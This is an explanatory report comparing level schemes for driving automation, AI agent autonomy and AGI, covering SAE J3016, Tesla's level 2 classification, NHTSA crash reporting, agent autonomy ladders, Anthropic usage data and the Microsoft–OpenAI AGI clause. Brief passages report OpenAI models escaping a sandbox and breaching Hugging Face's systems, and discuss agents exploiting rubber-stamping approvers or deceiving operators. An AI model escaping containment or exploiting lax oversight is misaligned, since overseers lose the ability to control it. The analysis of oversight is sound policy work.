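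J.D. Power, a market research company, has run larger surveys with partners including MIT's vehicle technology consortium, but they are harder to interpret. In 2021 it asked people to choose the best of seven definitions of a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle", and those who thought they knew more did worse. Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised the question in a Streetsblog opinion piece, *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*. SAE rejects the term "self-driving" and considers "fully automated" incorrect for level 4, yet the survey counted a description of level 4 as a right answer. Koopman argued that ordinary drivers had little hope of getting the terms right if three expert organisations couldn't.

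*Self-Driving Tech Confuses Consumers* (Hope, 2022) reports that the 2022 survey of 4,000 vehicle owners put its index of consumer readiness for automated vehicles at 39 out of 100, down three points. The owners used the same three terms, "assisted driving", "driver assistance" and "semi-autonomous", for both level 2 and level 3. Confusing these two levels is the most worrying mix-up on the scale, because drivers have to watch the road at level 2 but not at level 3. The survey can't show how much of the confusion came from SAE's scheme and how much from advertising.

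Drivers' trust in level 2 rose between 2019 and 2025, while their trust in levels 4 and 5 fell, according to the AAA Foundation's brief. In 2025, 47.2% were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions at level 2, compared with 80.6% at level 5. The yearly samples ranged from 1,804 to 2,218 people. Respondents watched a video explaining the levels before answering the questions, and the analysis included only licensed drivers who reported understanding at least some of the video.

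These drivers seem to treat a high level as a warning. But the results for level 5 depended heavily on the vehicle, with comfort rising for trains and subways and falling for taxis, buses and private cars, so people were responding to more than the level number. The foundation kept its definitions unchanged to allow comparison, but doubts that they reflect how drivers think about technology in daily life. Someone who has just watched a video about the levels also knows more about them than most car buyers do.

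### Tesla's level 2 classification

In 2020 Tesla began giving selected customers a trial version of software that could drive on city streets. The software, formally named "Autosteer on City Streets", was part of a package that Tesla sold as "Full Self-Driving". California requires permits for testing autonomous vehicles on public roads, so the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company what the feature was.

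ZeusNews' *Tesla Admits Current ‘Full Self-Driving Beta’ Will Always Be a Level 2* quotes Tesla lawyer Eric Williams, who wrote that City Streets kept the vehicle at level 2 and did not make it autonomous "under the DMV's definition". Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) describes a November 2020 letter in which Tesla listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather. These gaps supported the level 2 classification, under which the driver must notice what the system can't.

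Under J3016, a prototype has the level its maker intends for the finished product, so a company can't turn a level 4 design into level 2 by putting a test driver in the seat. The Deep Dive quotes a second letter, from December, in which Tesla said that it did not expect changes that would shift the whole driving task to the system, and that the final release would also be level 2. If that was Tesla's real intention, the level 2 label was correct under SAE's rules.

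However, only Tesla could know this. A company that is testing more advanced automation can try to avoid oversight by pointing to the human behind the wheel and claiming level 2, which Koopman calls the "level two loophole". SAE's text forbids this but includes no test that an outsider could use to detect it. This is probably the scheme's most serious weakness for regulators, because the company that would have to follow the stricter rules also chooses the level.

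The head of the California DMV's autonomous vehicles branch discussed City Streets with Tesla in March 2021 and was still corresponding about it in late April, according to emails in the department's records (California DMV, 2021). The department did not apply its autonomous vehicle rules to the feature. By January 2022 it was reconsidering that decision after videos of dangerous driving, according to Hawkins in *California is ‘revisiting’ Tesla’s Full Self-Driving beta in light of ‘dangerous’ videos*.

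The DMV did eventually act against Tesla, but over its advertising. On December 16, 2025, it announced that it was adopting a judge's finding that Tesla had used the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports Tesla's defence that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016.

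The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave the company 60 days to change its use of "Autopilot". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* confirms that the company did enough to keep selling cars. The ruling did not depend on the SAE level being wrong. If anything, the level helped the case against Tesla, because the name "Autopilot" misleads people when the product only assists the driver.

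### Crash reports and other duties

The federal government uses the levels more directly. Since 2021 NHTSA has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025, sets the current rules and takes its definitions of the levels from J3016. The rules apply if the vehicle's driving automation system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash.

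| Worst result of the crash | Level 2 in use | Level 3, 4 or 5 in use |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage of more than $1,000 | No report | Report the following month |

Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, a manufacturer's duty to report a crash can depend on the level of automation in use. Suppose a car hits a barrier at low speed and has to be towed, but no airbags deploy and nobody is hurt. If a level 3 feature was driving, the manufacturer must report the crash within five days of learning about it and faces penalties of up to $27,874 a day for missing the deadline. If a level 2 feature was steering and braking, the manufacturer does not have to report the crash. The order does not cover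 crashes at levels 0 and 1.

The 2025 amendment relaxed the rules. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that the amendment replaced a one-day deadline with the five-day one. NHTSA also added the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes the duties as significantly lighter but the basic structure as unchanged.

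NHTSA says the rules are stricter for levels 3 to 5 because of the "higher level of automation". There is a case for this, since no human supervises those systems and the agency wants to hear about their defects early. But NHTSA also notes that carmakers have installed level 2 systems on millions of vehicles, so the lighter rules cover the systems with far more exposure. The agency still learns of the serious level 2 crashes that manufacturers know about, but it misses the minor ones that might have given a warning.

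Under earlier versions of the order, some companies reported level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and others reported automated driving systems as level 2. NHTSA has been working with them to correct the records. Like SAE, the agency counts a prototype as an automated driving system if its maker intends it to reach level 3 or above, even when a safety operator sits in the car. This narrows Koopman's loophole but doesn't close it, because the classification still depends on the maker's intention.

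The order runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA has planned to make it permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. Other rules may also come to depend on the levels. In June 2026 the US Department of Transportation proposed no longer requiring brake pedals in cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

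Another plan would assess how well a system drives, which J3016 leaves out, as well as who is supposed to be driving. The regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website includes an NHTSA proposal to seek comment on how to assess the safety of automated driving systems. The agency expects to identify particular driving skills and measure them with objective, repeatable tests. The plan covers only levels 3 to 5, so a level 2 system that handles whole journeys would not have to pass.

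Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz planned to introduce a point-to-point driver-assistance system in selected California cities in December 2026. A driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed is level 2 under NHTSA's definitions, whether it follows a highway lane or takes someone across town.

### Koopman's alternative and the engineers' reply

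Koopman argues against using the SAE levels with consumers and legislators. *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (Koopman, 2021) proposes five modes of operation based on what the person has to do.

| Mode | Who drives | Who keeps the driving safe | Who handles other safety, such as children's seat belts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Person, with help | Person | Person |
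| Supervised | Vehicle | Person | Person |
| Automated | Vehicle | Vehicle | Person |
| Autonomous | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Road testing | Vehicle | Trained safety driver | Trained safety driver |

The modes don't match the levels exactly. Level 2 can be either "assistive" or "supervised", depending on whether the person still helps control the steering or speed. Levels 4 and 5 can be either "automated" or "autonomous". A truck that drives itself on the highway may still need someone to secure its cargo and deal with a crash, and J3016 doesn't cover those jobs. The modes also give a rough guide to who is responsible for driving errors. In "supervised" mode the driver is responsible unless the car does something that no reasonable person could have corrected, and in "automated" mode the driver isn't responsible.

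Koopman classes level 3 as "supervised". SAE would object to this most, because under its standard a person using a level 3 feature does not need to supervise it. Koopman argues that someone who may have to take over without notice is monitoring the car, whatever the standard calls it. He has a point about mechanical faults, which the person must notice unprompted. But the standard contradicts him on ordinary driving, where it requires the system to watch the road and ask for help in time. He also observes that companies mean different things by "level 3", and that some use "level 2+", which SAE has never defined.

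The road testing mode would have changed the Tesla case. Koopman thinks an untrained driver can reasonably supervise highway cruising but not a car that makes turns at intersections, which he would probably regard as a test vehicle. By that rule, City Streets would have needed trained drivers in 2020, whatever Tesla intended for the final release. An outsider can check the rule because it depends on what the car does on the road today. But it is one expert's judgement from 2021. A system that turned corners reliably enough might deserve an exception, or it might lead its driver to pay even less attention.

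But plainer names don't guarantee understanding. Seppelt and her colleagues tested the term "supervised driving", and people understood it no better than "partial driving automation". Koopman's modes might be clearer because each has a picture and a short instruction, such as "eyes on road", but that needs testing on drivers.

Engineers argue that the levels do the job they were made for, and Koopman agrees, since he offers his modes to complement the engineering use of the levels, not to replace it. A team that decides to build a level 3 feature for motorways knows that the feature must detect everything relevant on the road, recognise when it is about to leave its operating conditions, and ask for help early enough for a person to respond. If the team chooses level 4, it must also design a way for the car to reach a safe stop without help. Suppliers and test engineers outside the team can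 work from the same definitions.

*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary report from SAE, argues more broadly that common terminology helped the field learn, and that the standard developed too, at first serving technical work and later taking more account of human roles. The revisions partly support this. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between levels 3 and 4 among the main changes in the current version. The standard's international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision again.

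Under SAE's guiding principles, the standard should be useful in law, media and public discourse as well as in engineering. It has partly succeeded in law. NHTSA could adopt the definitions almost word for word, but regulators still have to take a manufacturer's intentions largely on trust. The case for its usefulness to the public is much weaker, because drivers in the MIT study often misjudged which tasks were theirs even with SAE's definitions in front of them.

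## Autonomy levels for AI agents

Autonomy levels for AI agents sort them by how much they do without a person's involvement. Like the SAE levels, most describe how work is divided between person and machine, not how well either does it. But a software agent can do many more kinds of work than a car, and giving it a new password can greatly increase the damage it could do without changing who supervises it. Most autonomy ladders don't account for the range of work an agent can do or the systems it can access.

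### Ten levels for undersea machines

Autonomy levels are much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. In the version that later researchers usually reproduce, a person does everything at level 1. The computer offers options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 up the computer acts alone, and the levels differ in whether it tells the person afterwards. It always does at level 7, and at level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

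*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each of these stages has its own degree of automation, because a single number for the whole job doesn't show which parts the computer does. A hospital system might collect and analyse scans without help, for example, but leave every treatment decision to a doctor.

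Researchers hoped that intermediate levels of automation would keep operators involved and aware of what was happening. This was one idea behind the experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). But Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

The US military also tried to use the levels, but in 2012 its advisers on the Defense Science Board told it to stop. Their report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, criticises the armed services for spending time and money on competing definitions of autonomy. Sheridan had meant his levels to describe who is doing what at a given moment, but planners read them as steps in a development programme. They then aimed for the computer functions that the next level required, rather than a combination of person and machine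 that worked. According to the Board, this produced brittle designs that needed extra staff whenever something unexpected happened.

The Board also objected that one system can be at several levels at once. A drone might fly between waypoints on its own while a person points its camera, and the division of work may change again for landing. The Board proposed that designers instead examine which tasks the computer does at each rank of user, how this changes during a mission and what the military gives up in exchange. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing to industry, repeated that advice three years later.

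The Board wanted the military to use more autonomy. It criticized levels on engineering grounds and didn't consider whether they could help a regulator. Its point that one system can operate at several levels at once still applies directly to software agents, which may edit files freely but ask before sending an email.

### The agent schemes of 2025

Three groups of researchers published new schemes for AI agents in the first half of 2025, and each group sorted something different.

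*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts programs into five levels by how much control the AI model has over what the program does next. The four researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the first level, the program prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between two paths. At the third, it picks a tool and the inputs for it, and at the fourth, it decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. The researchers use the levels to argue that risk grows as people give up control, and that nobody should build agents at the fifth level.

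Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role that the user plays.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off on consequential actions |
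| 5 | Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off-switch |

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats autonomy as a design decision. It describes how one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, would research the economic effects of generative AI at each of the five levels. The paper also separates autonomy from "agency", the capacity to act, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

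Feng and colleagues propose using the levels to certify agents. An outside body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would certify the highest level at which an agent operates with a given model, set of tools and environment. Adding a tool that can change a database could void the certificate. To find the level, testers would run the agent alone, then add increasing help from a user until it succeeded often enough. However, this test partly measures skill. A badly built agent that never stops to ask for input would fail alone, so it might get a lower level than a good agent even though it gives its user no more control.

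*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the single ladder with four scores, each from 0 to 5. They cover autonomy, on a scale adapted from the SAE levels; efficacy (how much the agent can change its environment, and how much that environment matters); the complexity of its goals; and the generality of its skills. The Go program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score 3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy and Claude scores 3. A Waymo car scores 4 for both. The paper proposes matching oversight to an agent's profile, with periodic review at autonomy level 1 and continuous monitoring at level 4.

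Level numbers and names mean different things in different schemes, as a comparison in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows. "Consultant" describes the AI at level 2 of Google DeepMind's scale but the user at level 3 of Feng's.

### One coding agent in three settings

Suppose a programmer runs a coding agent on a disposable copy of a company's software and approves every step. After a week the programmer turns on automatic approval. Later the agent also gets production credentials, the passwords to the live system that customers use.

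| Ladder | Every step approved | Automatic approval | Automatic approval and production credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Top | Top | Top |
| Feng and colleagues | 1 or 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: efficacy | 2 | 2 | 3 or 4 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Under Feng's scheme, a level 1 agent takes no action until the user approves it, which fits the first week. But a level 1 user also does the planning, and a programmer who just clicks "yes" to the agent's plan is closer to an approver, at level 4. On that reading, automatic approval doesn't change the level. On the Hugging Face ladder, the agent starts at the top level because it writes and runs code throughout, although Mitchell and her colleagues might not call it fully autonomous while a person approves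 each step.

When the agent gets credentials for a live database, only its efficacy score rises. Even that score takes some judgement, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, physical ones and those where people carry out the AI's suggestions, and a live database is none of these. Feng's certificates would also help, because the new access would trigger a fresh review even if the agent's autonomy level stayed the same.

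A hypothetical example shows how much an agent's credentials matter. The agent takes 500 steps a day and issues a destructive command once every 10,000 steps, or once every 20 days. A programmer who approves each step catches nine out of ten of these commands. Destroying a copy of the data costs $20, and destroying the live data costs $100,000.

| Expected loss per day | Disposable copy | Live system |
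|---|---|---|
| Every step approved | $0.10 | $500 |
| Automatic approval | $1 | $5,000 |

Automatic approval multiplies the expected loss by ten, and the credentials multiply it by 5,000. The expected loss is therefore 500 times as high for the closely supervised agent on the live system as for the unsupervised one on the copy. But autonomy matters far more when the agent has access to something valuable. Automatic approval adds 90 cents a day to the expected loss on the copy and $4,500 on the live system, so an official would need to know both the agent's level of autonomy and what it can access.

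### How much autonomy people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, but in other companies' software that used Claude, it could see only one "tool call" at a time, meaning a single action such as running a program or sending a message.

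The median stretch of work in Claude Code, from the agent's start to its next stop, lasted about 45 seconds. The cut-off for the longest 0.1% of stretches rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. This rise was steady, with no jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' trust and ambitions mattered as well as the models' abilities. Time is a crude measure of autonomy, though, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

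New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. The same product therefore operates at different autonomy levels for different people, so assigning it a single level would be wrong for many of them.

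For the other companies' software, the researchers had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls. It judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. The figure for human involvement is probably too high, since manual checks found that Claude sometimes saw a person where there was none. Use has kept growing. In a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, running to April 2026, the average Claude Code user spent 20 hours a week using the tool.

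*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) instead rates products. It covers 30 widely used agents and draws on public information and correspondence with developers. According to the project's summary, the AI Agent Index (2025), chat agents were at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents were at level 1 or 2 while customers were designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once in operation, which is consistent with the Defense Science Board's view of autonomy.

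These ratings depend heavily on what companies disclose. Only 23% of the companies had responded to the AI Agent Index by publication, with substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. Four of the 30 agents have their own system cards, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

### Whether approval is oversight

Feng and his colleagues worry that users who must approve every action may get bored and click "yes" without reading, which they call rubber-stamping, and that agents might exploit this to gain more freedom. Drivers of level 2 cars have a similar problem with attention. The user in Feng's scheme can also be another AI, so a level 1 agent may have no person directing it.

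Anthropic infers that experienced users supervise differently rather than less, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions fits this, but stopping a dangerous action is not among the five most common reasons for interrupting. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm. People also had some part in fewer of the tool calls on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), though mistakes are presumably harder to spot in complex work.

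Agents can provide some oversight by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

None of these figures measures how many bad actions people catch. Researchers could measure this by planting harmful steps in ordinary work and counting how many users refuse them. Without such a test, a low autonomy level is evidence that someone had a chance to object, which offers some protection but much less than an actual check.

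### Does risk rise with autonomy?

Mitchell and her colleagues are probably right, other things being equal, because an agent that works alone gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake, and an early mistake can spoil every later step. They reached their conclusion by reviewing research, product marketing, surveys and news reports, and considering values such as accuracy and safety one at a time. They did not compare how often agents at different levels cause harm.

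In Anthropic's data, Claude scored groups of tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated checks on whether a computer system was healthy scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. An official looking for high-stakes uses therefore shouldn't search by autonomy level alone. But the scores don't refute the argument that more autonomy brings more risk, because that argument is mostly about how likely an error is to get through, and the risk score reflects how bad the consequences could be. People may also give agents more freedom where mistakes do little harm, which would hide any effect of autonomy on harm.

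A higher autonomy level sometimes makes almost no difference to what people can do with an agent. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a single click of approval first. A safety test that counts only unaided success would rate the second agent as safer, although anyone willing to click could get the same result from it.

Autonomy levels are also based on the assumption that the user is a safeguard. If a criminal directs every step of a break-in, the agent stays at a low autonomy level, but its capability and the developer's safeguards matter much more than its autonomy.

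### Uses in rules and policy

NHTSA could write crash-reporting rules around the driving levels because the industry had already agreed on one text defining them. In 2025, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found no standard way to classify or measure the autonomy of AI agents, and a lawmaker who wanted to borrow a scale would still have to choose among several. The clearest example of a scale being adopted is in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a risk-management guide for organisations that build their own agents. It uses Feng's five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

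Anthropic argues against laws that would require a person to approve every agent action, because they would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer rules about whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents that mandatory approval would make less convenient. It found that experienced users move away from approving each step, but it did not show that their new habits catch as many mistakes. A narrower rule could require approval only for irreversible actions, which would affect fewer than one tool call in a hundred if Anthropic's estimate is roughly right.

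## Levels of artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most mental tasks at least as well as a person. AGI levels mark steps towards and beyond that point. Unlike autonomy levels, they mainly rate how well a system performs and on how many tasks. The two best-known sets come from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. AGI has also served as a legal threshold, because for years some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end when OpenAI reached it.

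### DeepMind's grid

"Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, compares nine earlier definitions of AGI and draws six principles from them. A definition should be about what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious. It should require both breadth and skill. It should cover mental tasks, including learning new ones, but not physical tasks. It should count what a system could do even if nobody has deployed it. The tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life. The definition should also set out several stages of progress toward AGI, not just the endpoint.

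"Levels of AGI" cites the SAE levels of driving automation as a precedent for its last principle, but its own levels depend on a system's performance rather than its maker's intent.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No AI | None | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
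| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be "artificial superintelligence") |

These placements date from September 2023, and the researchers call them approximate. They have since revised the paper and renamed level 4, which was originally "Virtuoso".

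The percentiles compare a system with adults who have the skill in question. To be rated Competent at writing English, a system has to do as well as the median adult who is literate and fluent in English, which is harder than matching the median person. The researchers don't apply this strictly. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, which is a much lower bar than matching the top tenth of people who draw well.

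A system earns a level in the general column by reaching that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. The paper doesn't list the tasks or fix the share that counts as "most", though the researchers expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. They deliberately proposed no benchmark, so any placement of a new model is an estimate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who score AI agents on four separate scales, object that the grid treats breadth as all or nothing. They prefer five degrees of generality, according to *Defining AI Agents*.

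The grid explains much of the disagreement about whether AGI exists, because people use definitions of the term that can be three levels apart. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGI, using a definition that corresponds to level 1. Many other definitions fit level 2. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which Morris and her colleagues match to level 4.

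### How a level hides a peak

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, one of which is finding unknown flaws in software, and a system earns a level by meeting that level's standard on at least 90 tasks. Here are three hypothetical systems.

| | General model with a peak | General model without one | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Better than any human | 20th percentile | Better than any human |
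| The other 99 tasks | 55th percentile | 92nd percentile | Can't do them |
| Place on the grid | Competent AGI (2) | Expert AGI (3) | Superhuman Narrow AI (5) |

The first model could help someone break into a hospital's computers, yet it ranks below a model that is poor at finding flaws. A model's level depends on the standard it meets across most tasks, so the first model's peak has no effect on its level. An average would barely reflect the peak either. A model at the 55th percentile on every task would have a mean of 55, and adding the peak would raise the mean to only 55.45.

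The specialist shares a cell with Stockfish, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so someone who knew only the cell could not tell which of the three to worry about. Percentiles also don't distinguish between programs that outperform every human. Level 5 would include both a program slightly better than the world's best security researcher and one that found a thousand times as many flaws.

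Real models also have peaks in particular skills. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hard cybersecurity test, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A label such as "Competent AGI" or "Expert AGI" leaves out this kind of result, although a benchmark score isn't a percentile of human experts.

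Morris and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that a Competent AGI may be superhuman at some tasks. They want developers to publish the mixture of levels in a model's documentation, since the grid could mislead readers who see only the overall level. They also warn that the order in which a system acquires skills could matter for safety, for example if it mastered chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics. They lean towards including dangerous abilities in a future AGI benchmark, but acknowledge that a public test could help criminals train systems to have them.

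### What the levels say about danger

The DeepMind researchers expect each level to bring new risks and remove some old ones, so they don't treat a higher level as simply more dangerous. An Expert AGI would probably make fewer mistakes in carrying out tasks than a Competent one, but it could put many people out of work. They think extreme risks, including threats to human survival, are most likely to emerge at levels 4 and 5 of the general column, where a system might deceive its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. Below Expert AGI, and for every narrow system, they think danger is more likely to come from what people do, by accident or on purpose. They say a fuller analysis of each level's risks is a critical step still to be taken.

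They also think that risk depends on how people use a system, and so they add a separate scale for autonomy.

| Autonomy level | The person's part | AI likely to make it practical | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No AI | Does everything | None | Those that exist already |
| 1 Tool | Controls the task and automates small parts | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
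| 2 Consultant | Calls on the AI for substantial help | Expert Narrow AI, Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3 Collaborator | Works with the AI as an equal | Expert Narrow AI, Competent AGI | Attachment to AI as if it were a person, rapid social change |
| 4 Expert | Gives guidance or does parts of the task | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui |
| 5 Agent | None | Exceptional AGI, superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

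Greater capability makes higher autonomy practical but doesn't require it. A laboratory with an Expert AGI could still choose to use it as a tool. The researchers argue that using both scales allows a more nuanced assessment of risk than capability alone. This seems right, because a highly capable system would have the same capability rating whether it only answered questions or acted unsupervised.

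The last row of the table is out of date, however. It ties full autonomy to Exceptional AGI and lists misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims its operators didn't intend, as a risk that arrives with it. But Anthropic's data on its coding agent showed that people already let agents work alone without Exceptional AGI. And Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) recounts how it emerged in July 2026 that OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, and breached Hugging Face's systems.

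If those models were below Expert AGI, the breach is some evidence against the view that danger at that stage comes mostly from people. But nobody can establish their level without the missing benchmark, so the paper's predictions about risk are hard to test even three years later.

### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shared its own five levels with staff. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists them.

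| Stage | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Converse |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems at a human level |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions |
| 4 | Innovators | Aid in invention |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an organization |

OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at the first stage and close to the second. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, adds that a "reasoner" should solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. Goldman also notes that AGI is not on the list. AGI might arrive with an invention at stage 4, with stage 5, or at a later stage that OpenAI had not described.

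Going by the wording alone, OpenAI's models have since reached the third stage and probably the fourth. GPT-6 Astra works directly inside other software, and it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, according to Axios. But the fourth stage's description, "aid in invention", is loose enough that people could disagree about which model qualified first.

The main objection to the stages is that they name products and uses, not risks. They also may not be in order of difficulty. A grocery shop is an organization that can run without anyone who invents things or has a doctorate. An AI that ran one would be at stage 5, three stages above a "reasoner" that could talk a novice through making a pathogen. Like most autonomy ladders, the stages also leave out what an agent can access, so an agent that only books tennis courts ranks the same as one that holds a bank's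 passwords.

OpenAI can reasonably answer that it drew up the stages to track progress and has a separate system for rating dangerous capabilities. The list is a clear, easily remembered description of what the company hopes to build next. It is misleading only if someone outside the company takes stage 5 for the dangerous one.

### AGI in the Microsoft contract

AGI has mattered most as a contract term. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the wording from that point. OpenAI's rules let its own board determine when the company had attained AGI, and excluded any such system from Microsoft's licence.

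The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a commercial dispute. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a more concrete one, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the older condition about outperforming people at valuable work.

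Profit is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A model that is very good at selling advertising might pass the test, while one that could shut down a power grid might fail because it earns nothing. The companies weren't trying to measure danger, but their test shows how much the meaning of "AGI" can change when money depends on it.

They revised the terms twice more.

| Terms | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What would change if it did |
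|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft would have no licence to the AGI system |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Revenue sharing, Microsoft's exclusivity and its access to research methods would end |
| From April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

The October terms that Microsoft (2025) announced were already less drastic than the old ones. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. Its access to confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Limits on computing power would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared AGI. The companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*.

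On February 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took that phrase to mean that the AGI condition was gone.

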